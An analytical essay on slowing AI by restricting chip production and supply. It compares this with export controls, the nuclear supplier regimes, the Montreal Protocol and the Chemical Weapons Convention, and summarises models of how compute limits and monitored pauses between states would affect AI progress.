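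The Soviet Union did much worse than Germany partly because its needs changed faster. Germany needed the same nitrates in 1918 as in 1914, but by the time a Soviet factory had mastered the chips of 1975, they were obsolete. China faces the same problem as the Soviet Union for now, because ASML and SK Hynix still improve their products every year or two.

A coordinated slowdown could remove this advantage. If the parties agreed to stop building better AI chips, a state working in secret would have a fixed target, as BASF did. The agreement would need either to let suppliers keep improving their machines or to rely on inspectors to find the secret work.

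Unity among suppliers mattered less when the target had a good alternative. Harrison notes that Britain did not achieve a complete blockade until the United States, the largest neutral trader, entered the war in April 1917. But Chilean nitrate had stopped reaching Germany more than two years earlier, and Germany had already replaced it. Unity matters more when the target has no alternative, because leaks are then its main way to get the input. Unity is easier to maintain for EUV machines because one company sells them and any of three allied governments can stop production. Restricting HBM requires only South Korea and the United States to agree, as long as CXMT remains small. CoCom had to hold fifteen governments together, and thousands of companies sold the goods on its lists.

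### Why famous cases are a poor sample

Harrison estimates that at least 80 percent of what historians think they know about economic warfare comes from one country, Germany, between 1914 and 1945. Germany had the world's best chemists and an efficient state, and it was fighting for survival, so most countries would have adapted less well.

The well-known cases probably make targets look more resilient than they usually are. People retell the stories of nitrate and Schweinfurt because the outcomes surprised them. A state that quietly gave up a weapon because it ran short of an alloy leaves much less to write about.

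When Japan overran South-East Asia in early 1942, the United States lost 97 percent of its natural rubber supply. It had no satisfactory substitute for use in tyres, and the shortage hampered American forces even though the country was the richest in the world and eventually built a synthetic rubber industry. American chemists knew in principle how to make synthetic rubber but had no large plants, which is close to China's present position in EUV.

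In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and here too the target had no good replacement. Japan did not give in, and according to the VoxEU commentary, the embargo helped bring on the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan then seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. An invader could not take over EUV production in the same way, because the machines need parts and engineers from several countries. But a government that expected to lose all access to advanced chips might still decide to fight while it had some left.

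## Past agreements to restrict goods with civilian uses

Governments have also accepted limits on their own trade in nuclear equipment, ozone-depleting chemicals, and the ingredients of chemical weapons, all of which have peaceful uses. Only the ozone agreement made its members stop producing something they wanted, and it depended on the availability of substitutes, which AI chips lack. The nuclear and chemical weapons agreements let civilian industry keep running, so they are better models for inspection than for cutting production.

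### The nuclear trigger list

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. Members may export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check how the buyer uses it. These checks are called *safeguards*.

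The treaty did not define the equipment, so in 1971 fifteen supplier states began meeting under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to write a list. The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), a collection of official documents, includes the Zangger Committee's account of how the list works. Exporting a listed item "triggers" safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty must promise not to use the item for nuclear explosives, accept inspection, and impose the same terms if it resells the item. The committee's decisions are not legally binding, but its 39 members, including China and Russia, apply them through their own export laws.

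India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven nuclear suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, set up what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It published guidelines in 1978 and then did little until 1991. By then Iraq had shown that a state could buy unlisted industrial goods and use them to build listed equipment itself. In 1992 the group added a second list, for goods with both nuclear and other uses, and began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities.

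The group has 48 member governments and no secretariat. Each government decides on its own export licences, but members tell each other when they refuse to export an item on the second list, and they consult before selling what another has refused. According to the NPT Briefing Book, they have turned down few sales to NPT members, and the group has no mechanism for limiting supply. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty and whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Slowing AI would require much more than these rules, which influence where goods go without reducing how much is traded.

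### Why enrichment became the controlled step

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons use around 90 percent. Gas centrifuges raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas at high speed. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing the weapon material the hardest step in making a bomb. Suppliers therefore restrict enrichment, and the reprocessing that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, more tightly than they restrict reactors.

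The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapon material. A plant that supplies one large power reactor could switch to weapon material in days and make enough for dozens of weapons a year. McGoldrick (2011) points out in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* that a state could also build such a plant legally and then leave the NPT at three months' notice.

Most countries with nuclear power have never sought to enrich uranium, because a small number of reactors does not justify the cost. Countries that want the option resent the rules on exporting enrichment technology. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened those rules in 2011, some members feared discrimination by the handful of countries that process nearly all commercial fuel, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011).

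### How the Khan network got round the controls

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for Urenco, a British, German and Dutch uranium enrichment company. He copied its centrifuge designs, took them home, and bought much of what Pakistan needed through his European contacts. He later supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* reports that Libya ordered a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges from the A.Q. Khan network, and that the plant required about a million parts. The network had many of them made at a factory in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. It divided the work so that few of the firms or customs officers saw anything resembling an enrichment plant. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, describing components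 designed in one country, made in a second, shipped through a third and assembled in a fourth.

Much of this nuclear trade broke no explicit law. Fitzpatrick explains in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* that buyers exploited gaps between national export rules. In October 2003 the authorities seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya from a German ship in Italy. The parts were the fourth shipment from a factory in Malaysia. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme soon afterwards.

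### How long the controls delayed nuclear programmes

Nobody has a firm estimate of how much supplier controls delayed nuclear weapons projects, but the history of those projects suggests an upper limit. According to Hymans (2012), all seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and those three took about 17 years. If supplier controls caused the whole difference, they added about ten years to the successful projects and helped to stop several others.

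Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives the controls much less credit. Nuclear weapons projects were already slowing in the 1970s and 1980s, when the controls were weak. Iraq hid a programme from inspectors for years and spent about a billion dollars on it, yet produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. Hymans blames political leaders who overruled their scientists and promoted loyal people over competent ones.

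The physicist Scott Kemp is even more sceptical, arguing in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he allows that controls can make things worse for a programme that is already badly run.

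The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe makes the best case for the controls in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). She argues that when suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against each other and get equipment on looser terms. The United States and the Soviet Union curbed this competition after 1974. Seven states had acquired nuclear weapons by then, two more did by 1990, and one has since. These dates fit both her theory and Hymans's, and ten cases are too few to decide between them. Gheorghe expects the great powers to cooperate less as their rivalry grows, which would also weaken an agreement on chips.

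Hymans and Kemp both imply that supply controls work best against states that manage large projects badly. China does not fit that description. Although it was poor and diplomatically isolated, it tested its first nuclear bomb nine years after starting work, three years ahead of its own target.

### How the Montreal Protocol cut production

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, blew insulating foam and cleaned electronics. They also destroyed the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit both the production and the consumption of CFCs, with consumption defined as

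$$\text{consumption} = \text{production} + \text{imports} - \text{exports}.$$

Production excludes anything a country destroys or turns into other chemicals. Each country multiplies the tonnage of each substance by the substance's *ozone depletion potential*, which measures how much a tonne of it damages the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11, and then adds up the results. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1, a tonne of the fire-fighting gas halon 1301 as 10, and a tonne of the coolant HCFC-22 as 0.055.

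A country that made 100 tonnes of CFC-11, imported 10 and exported 30 would be counted as consuming 80. The limit on consumption kept rich countries from closing their own plants and buying from abroad instead, while the limit on production kept manufacturers from expanding by exporting. From 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the protocol, so these sales counted towards the exporting country's own consumption limit.

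The same arithmetic would suit AI chips, which are mostly made in one country and used in others. H100 equivalents could replace ozone depletion potential, but they would have to be revised regularly, because a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and software, whereas the damage from a tonne of CFC-11 stays the same.

The first version of the protocol was mild. Industrialised countries had to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level in 1989, then cut them by 20 percent from 1993 and by half from 1998. As the evidence of damage grew and substitutes arrived, members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, then moved the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had to freeze consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. The protocol was easier to sign because it started with a modest limit that members could tighten. This approach is less attractive for AI, where a few years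 of growth could make the first limit irrelevant.

### Why countries joined

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-members of refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products that contained CFCs. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of these restrictions did much to make membership nearly universal, because each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer countries to trade with.

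The Montreal Protocol's fund paid developing countries the extra cost of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals, such as re-equipping a refrigerator factory. China and India joined the protocol only after its members had agreed to create the fund. Donors have contributed about $5 billion since 1991. That is less than ASML earned from service and upgrades in 2025, so compensating those who lose from a chip agreement would cost far more.

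The largest countries also had a selfish reason to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that controlling CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion. It valued the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. By contrast, a country that limits its own AI chips while others continue gets little safety benefit and loses its lead.

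Substitutes kept the cost low, although many were not on sale in 1987. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped developing substitutes around 1980 because customers would not pay more for them. Once the protocol guaranteed a market, DuPont and its competitors could sell new coolants at higher prices. Some users needed no substitute. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, redesigned its soldering so that circuit boards did not need cleaning with CFCs, and reported saving money.

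### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can detect cheating without entering a factory. If the atmosphere holds $B$ tonnes and the gas has an average lifetime of $\tau$ years, emissions are

$$E = \frac{dB}{dt} + \frac{B}{\tau}.$$

The atmosphere held about 5.4 million tonnes in 2012, and the lifetime is 52 years, so natural processes destroyed about 104,000 tonnes a year. The amount in the air was falling by only about 50,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have added about 54,000 tonnes a year. Most of this could have leaked from old foam and refrigerators.

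In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They attributed part of the change to shifting air circulation but estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 in secret. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

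In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They found that the region's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The monitoring network had too few stations to locate the rest.

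China increased inspections and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, as Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes, lower than before emissions rose. The breach had lasted about six years, and the factories responsible went unnoticed for most of that time.

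The illegal emissions amounted to about 4 percent of the late-1980s peak of around 350,000 tonnes a year. The ozone layer could tolerate emissions that small for a few years. But 4 percent of Nvidia's output for 2026 has about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output. AI chips leave no trace in the air, so inspectors would have to find a breach of that size by other means.

### Chemical weapons and civilian factories

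Many ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary industrial chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons completely and sorts the chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them.

| Category | Typical civilian use | Members must declare | Inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapon agents and their closest precursors | Almost none; small amounts for medicine and research | All production, with a limit of one tonne held per country | All declared production sites |
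| Schedule 2: other important precursors | Limited, such as inks and flame retardants | Plants handling more than 1 tonne a year, less for a few very toxic chemicals | Above 10 times the declaration level |
| Schedule 3: chemicals made in bulk | Large, such as plastics and pesticides | Plants making more than 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Very large | Most plants making more than 200 tonnes a year | A selection |

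The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, compares the declarations with trade records and sends inspectors to the plants. Before the pandemic it carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, from a list of roughly 5,000 plants. That averaged about one visit per plant every twenty years, though inspectors go to riskier plants more often. An inspectorate making 240 visits a year could check every leading-edge chip fab in the world several times a year, since there are only a few dozen.

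Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets, and the convention deals with this through *managed access*. A company may cover equipment or switch off screens as long as it shows inspectors by some other means that it is making nothing forbidden. Chipmakers would probably demand the same for their masks, but inspectors would need to see the masks.

The American chemical industry nevertheless supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. Countries that joined would stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members in 2000, so the industry's trade association estimated that staying out would put up to $600 million in annual sales at risk. The United States ratified the convention days before it took effect.

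Any member may also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No government used this power in the convention's first 25 years. Accusing another state in public is a serious step, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but its forces kept some sarin and used it in 2017. They also dropped chlorine, which is not on the convention's schedules of controlled chemicals because water treatment and industry use so much of it. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. An agreement on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could have a similar gap, since graphics memory is a weaker substitute that is too widely used to ban.

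The Australia Group, an informal group of supplier countries, supplements the Chemical Weapons Convention with export controls. It began in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons with materials bought from Western companies. Its members include 42 countries and the European Union, but not China or Russia. They control exports of more precursors than the convention lists, and of equipment such as corrosion-resistant reaction vessels. Members consult each other before making a sale that another member has refused.

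Iran and some other members of the convention complain that the group restricts their trade even though they have accepted the same inspections as everyone else. China could make the same complaint if it joined a slowdown while the United States kept its export controls. The US government would have to decide which controls to lift and when, because an agreement that lifted none would look like the existing restrictions with inspections added.

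### What made each agreement hold or leak

| | Nuclear supplier rules | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers? | At first, but many states can now build centrifuges | Yes, led by a few large companies | No, thousands of plants |
| Can outsiders measure the product? | Yes, from samples taken on site | Yes, from the air | Yes, from samples taken on site |
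| Payment for those who lose | Help with civil nuclear power | A fund for developing countries | Very little |
| Penalty for staying out | Restricted supply, with an exception for India | Loss of trade in CFCs and products containing them | Loss of trade in some chemicals |
| Main leak | Parts bought through loosely regulated countries | Illegal foam-making in China | Weapons kept secretly, and unlisted chemicals |

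The number of producers mattered less than their incentive to cheat. There are far more chemical plants than there ever were CFC plants, but most chemical companies had no wish to make weapons and lost almost nothing by complying. China's many illegal foam-makers cheated because CFC-11 was a little cheaper than the alternatives. An AI company deprived of new chips would have a much greater incentive to cheat.

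Trade penalties worked when an agreement's members bought and sold most of the product, as members of a chip agreement would. A country that refused to join could lose access to HBM, lithography machines and their servicing. The threat would be most credible against smaller countries, because China has domestic versions of all three at some stage of development and shutting out such a large market would be expensive.

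### Comparing EUV machines with enrichment plants

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares controls on the chip supply chain to limits on uranium enrichment. Nuclear material and AI chips both have civilian and military uses, require large investments to produce, can be counted, and come from concentrated industries. EUV lithography machines are the closest equivalent to enrichment plants, because each performs the most difficult step in turning a common raw material into a sensitive product.

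EUV machines are much harder to copy than centrifuges. The Libyan order came to about 100 parts per centrifuge, while an EUV machine has more than 100,000. A smuggling network could supply spare parts for an EUV machine, but it would struggle to assemble one and keep it running.

Fabs that use EUV machines are harder to hide than centrifuge plants. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, no more than an average restaurant, and leaks so little gas that Wood and colleagues consider a hidden plant practically undetectable unless inspectors know where to look. One EUV machine draws about a megawatt, and the fab needs huge amounts of purified water and a steady supply of gases.

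A small leak of restricted goods would also do less harm under an AI agreement than under a nuclear one. One modest centrifuge plant can produce a country's first bomb, whereas training a leading AI model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so inspectors could miss a few machines without the AI agreement failing.

The nuclear comparison is less encouraging for what the machines produce. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapon material by measuring the share of uranium-235, but no similar measurement separates wafers for AI from wafers for phones. Ansari adds that chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation for border detectors to find. A trained model is even harder to control, because anyone who obtains a copy can make more.

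Uranium enrichment and EUV lithography both have alternatives that lead to the same product. Nuclear suppliers restrict reprocessing as well as enrichment because reprocessing yields plutonium, which can replace enriched uranium in a bomb. An EUV agreement would likewise have to cover immersion lithography, which has far more civilian uses than reprocessing does.

The biggest difference is in demand. A country without enrichment can buy its fuel abroad and run the same reactors. Wood and colleagues estimate that even if making the fuel at home cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10 percent more, so owning the centrifuges makes very little financial difference. Demand for AI chips, by contrast, is still rising, and Nvidia's customers cannot buy as many as they want.

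Those customers have no harmless substitute. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food, which another gas could provide. AI companies want computing power, which is what a slowdown would limit, so any substitute that satisfied them would defeat the agreement. Governments could reduce the harm by exempting chips for narrow uses such as medical imaging, but these chips do much the same arithmetic as the ones that train large models, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody connected thousands of them to train one.

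## How much a cut in chip supply would slow AI, according to models

A limit on new AI chips would slow AI only gradually, because companies would keep using the chips they already have. If governments froze production at today's rate, the world would need about six years to add the computing power it would otherwise add in two. How much AI itself would slow is far less certain. Two recent models give very different estimates, mainly because one leaves out AI systems that do AI research and the other focuses on them.

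### Chips in use and chips being made

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the number of advanced AI chips in the world at 20.2 million. The figure comes from Epoch AI and is in H100 equivalents, so it measures computing power, not the number of physical chips. It includes all chips sold by the end of 2025, whether or not they were running. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were operating at that point.

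The stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that growth had slowed a little, to 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the total sold would pass 50 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) provides a rough check. It reports that the largest sites held 12 million H100 equivalents in July, or 27 percent of the world's deployed computing power. That implies a total of 44 million, which is probably too high for July because the 12 million includes data centres still under construction.

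To see what a limit would do, suppose that installed compute is 1 today and doubles every six months. New chips then add 11.6 percent of today's stock each month at the start ($\ln 2/6 = 0.116$), and more each month after that. If governments allow only a fraction $f$ of today's output, the stock after $t$ months is

$$K(t) = 1 + 0.116\,f\,t.$$

Doubling every six months is faster than the present trend, so the last column repeats the calculation with growth of 2.6-fold a year.

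| Limit on output | Stock after 24 months, if it was doubling every six months | Stock after 24 months, if it was growing 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6.8 |
| Frozen at today's rate | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Halved | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Production stops | 1 | 1 |

In the faster example, a freeze would leave the stock only 15 percent smaller after six months than it would be with no limit. The gap then widens quickly, because under a freeze the stock grows by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. The stock would take nearly eleven years to reach 16 times its starting size in the faster example, and six years to reach 6.8 times its starting size in the slower one.

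These figures assume a limit on computing power. If the limit were on the number of chips or on spending, better chip designs would still add computing power every year. Arithmetic speed may also be too narrow a measure. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Chips also wear out, typically after three to six years, Epoch AI estimates. Retirements have little effect on the total stock while sales are growing this fast, because chips shipped in the last two years make up most of it, according to *AI Chip Sales*, also from Epoch AI. They would matter more after a halt in production. If every chip lasted exactly three years, about a third of the stock would be gone after two years without production, compared with about 2 percent if every chip lasted six years. Owners would probably run their chips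 for longer in a shortage, since one reason to retire a chip is that a better one is for sale.

The leading developers could also keep growing for a while by taking over chips that others use now. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other uses. If OpenAI and Anthropic went from 20 to 80 percent of a fixed stock, their computing power would quadruple, which is about how much OpenAI's grew in each of the last two years. A complete halt in production might therefore take a year to start slowing them. A year is an upper limit, because Google and Meta own about a third of the stock and need it for their own work. Olson described the same kind of diversion for ball bearings.

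### How soon a cut would be felt

How long a cut takes to affect the compute in use depends on where in the production line it falls. The second column of the next table uses the manufacturing times given earlier for packaging, memory and logic wafers. The third adds Epoch AI's range of three to six months for getting delivered chips into service. The last column shows how much the compute in use would grow before the cut affected it, if growth continued at 2.6-fold a year.

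| What stops | Until chip deliveries fall | Until compute in use stops growing | Growth before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | About 2 months | 5–8 months | 1.5 to 1.9-fold |
| Shipments of HBM | About 2 months, plus buyers' loose stacks | 5–8 months or more | 1.5 to 1.9-fold or more |
| New HBM wafers | 5–6 months | 8–12 months | 1.9 to 2.6-fold |
| New logic wafers | 5–7 months | 8–13 months | 1.9 to 2.8-fold |
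| Sales of new scanners | They don't fall, but may grow more slowly after some years | It doesn't stop | No limit |

Stocks of finished chips would lengthen the delay in every row. A cut in the supply of a gas or photoresist would take longer still to have an effect, because fabs could keep working until their own stocks ran out. However, installation may be getting faster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to bring delivered hardware into service, and by the end of that year it was giving the time in weeks.

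Even if an agreement stopped all logic wafer production on the day it took effect, the world's computing power could still double before growth ended. Cutting packaging or shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would take effect several months sooner. Cutting the supply of lithography scanners would take far longer to have an effect, especially while AI chip designers can still outbid phone makers for wafers.

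### Why chips might set the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most direct attempt to link computing power to AI progress. It measures progress by *time horizon*, a metric from METR, a research group that tests AI models. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

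Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

The time horizon $Y$ depends on the product of training compute $C$ and algorithm quality $A$. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute $E$. A positive $\beta$ means that each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help.

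1. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms end up improving at a steady rate too, equal to $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth of $E$. If they improved faster than that, the remaining ideas would become harder to find faster than extra experiments could make up for.
2. The time horizon grows at the combined rate of $C$ and $A$, multiplied by a factor $\gamma$, the percentage by which task length rises when training compute rises by 1 percent.
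3. Since 2019 the time horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates. That is possible only if $\gamma$ has stayed constant.
4. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, the growth of the time horizon is therefore $\gamma(1+\lambda/\beta)$ times the growth of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45, so a model trained with ten times the compute and the same algorithms could do tasks about 2.8 times as long. They take $\lambda/\beta$ to be 0.95, based on earlier work on OpenAI, which means that nearly half of the effect of compute comes through better algorithms. Chip limits are so effective in the model because a shortage would hold back both training and the search for better algorithms.

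Testing step 3 required models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. The paper used two families released in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and plotted task length against training compute on logarithmic scales. A constant $\gamma$ should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points, and for 95 percent after a correction for the larger Llama models having too little training data for their size.

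The check is encouraging but limited, because it covers only two families and most of the task lengths were inferred from scores on other tests. The lines also flatten slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, $\gamma$ falls as compute rises, and a slowdown would cause longer delays than those in the main forecast.

That forecast is based on OpenAI's own plans for spending on compute, which stay close to the past trend until about 2028 and then fall below it. AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month, with 50 percent reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80 percent reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder goals are delayed more because AI reaches them after more years of slow growth. Growth in spending has not slowed yet, which fits the plans. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was still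 tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling.

Whitfill and colleagues did not model a treaty, but their result can be applied to one. At OpenAI, compute and time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, so growth in the stock of chips gives a rough estimate of growth in task length. If the stock were growing 2.6-fold a year at the outset, the tasks AI can complete would become 6.8 times as long in two years with no limit, 2.9 times as long if chip output were held at its current level, and twice as long if output were halved. These estimates are inferences and assume that developers' compute rises and falls with the world's.

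The proportional rule doesn't hold if chip production stops completely. It would predict no progress at all, because it describes a steady state, but algorithms would keep improving for some time after compute stopped growing. With a constant $E$ in the second equation and $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1, algorithms would be 3.4 to 5 times better after two years, instead of about 12 times. The tasks AI could do would be about twice as long, instead of 11 times. AI would therefore keep improving for years after production stopped, even in a model where compute is the only input to research.

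### Better algorithms and automated research

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about 3.5-fold each year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about twofold to 37-fold. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model of fixed ability falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware and competition account for part of the drop.

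All these gains happened while compute was growing fast, so they can't show how many would continue without new chips. According to a figure that Whitfill and colleagues use in one of their checks, training takes only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, so developers evidently think experiments are worth a lot of hardware.

In the main text of their paper, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the only input to research, which rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. In an appendix, they add human researchers, who account for two-thirds of the combined research input, and experiments account for the rest. Halving the growth of compute then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

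That small change depends on how fast the research staff grows. The appendix uses OpenAI's past rate, 1.6-fold a year. If compute stopped growing altogether, staff growth at that rate would, by the same formula, double the time horizon only about every five years. If AI agents made the effective workforce grow tenfold a year instead, the time horizon would double roughly once a year, a little more than half as fast as in the recent past. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, but it shows how much the forecast depends on whether AI agents count as researchers.

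AI agents already do part of the work of AI research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month. This measures how much the agents are used rather than what they discover, and such fast growth can't last long. The agents also need chips, so if supply were limited, a laboratory that wanted to run more agents would have to take computing power from its customers or its experiments, or run each agent with less.

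In the appendix's formula, labour can also replace experiments without limit. But if a thousand agents are waiting for the same test to finish, adding another thousand achieves little. Nobody has settled how much clever researchers can achieve with fewer experiments, and the case for chip limits depends more on the answer than on any fact about the supply chain.

### How chip growth weakens a pause

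The economist Li Gan starts from the opposite assumption. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, AI does much of the research, and each improvement makes the next one come faster. The story begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Progress follows

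$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2},$$

where $F$ is capability, running from 0 to 1, $K$ is installed compute and $x$ is the share of it that goes to research. The factor $\phi(F)$ rises tenfold along the way, as better models do better research. The square root means that four times the compute only doubles the pace, so if compute doubles every six months, research capacity doubles every year.

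In this model, a limit on chips alone slows progress only a little. If developers carried on with their research, freezing chip output at the start would stretch the 18 months to about 21. Halving output would stretch them to about 24, and stopping production to about 32. Gan does not report these figures, but they follow from the equation. Under Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, stopping production would end progress altogether. Both models may be roughly right, however, because they describe different stages. Progress depends heavily on new chips until AI can do most of the research, after which the chips already installed may be enough. A limit would then slow AI far more if governments adopted it early.

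Gan considers a different remedy, a pause in which the United States and China both stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. Each must be able to respond in time if the other secretly resumes. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The follower makes some of its progress by copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

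Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme launched later would have more chips and would catch up sooner. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after 12 months of pause and to 5.7 months after 24, even though neither country has broken the agreement and the gap between their models has not changed.

To find out when this becomes fatal, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond in time. Suppose that monitoring produces findings at a rate of $m$ a month, and that the victim has $w$ months to act. A cheat then escapes with probability $e^{-mw}$, and cheating doesn't pay if

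$$3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1 - e^{-mw}) \le 2.5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad mw \ge 0.383.$$

Monitors need to catch only about a third of cheats, because a country that is caught loses so much. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 for every unit of $m$, and neither country will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. The highest rate they will accept is therefore $1.5/27 = 0.056$ findings a month. At that rate, the shortest window in which monitors would catch enough cheats is $0.383/0.056$, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that in month 18.9. From then on, the monitoring needed to keep both countries honest would lower their payoffs by more than the agreement raises them.

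Chip production therefore matters to a pause even if the parties have promised not to use the new chips for research. Gan finds that if compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. For slower growth, a simpler version with two equally capable countries can be solved by hand. In that version, the agreement lasts until month 12.4 if a lead of 12 months' progress would be decisive. If the window still started at 12 months but compute doubled only once a year, the agreement would last until about month 22. If chip output were held constant, it would last until about month 32, close to the end of the 36-month pause that Gan considers. If production stopped, the window would not shrink. The last three results are inferences from Gan's equations.

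The direction of this effect depends on only two assumptions, that compute keeps growing and that more compute makes research faster. If both hold, a secret programme gets faster every month. The dates also depend on the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, which Gan chose for illustration. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

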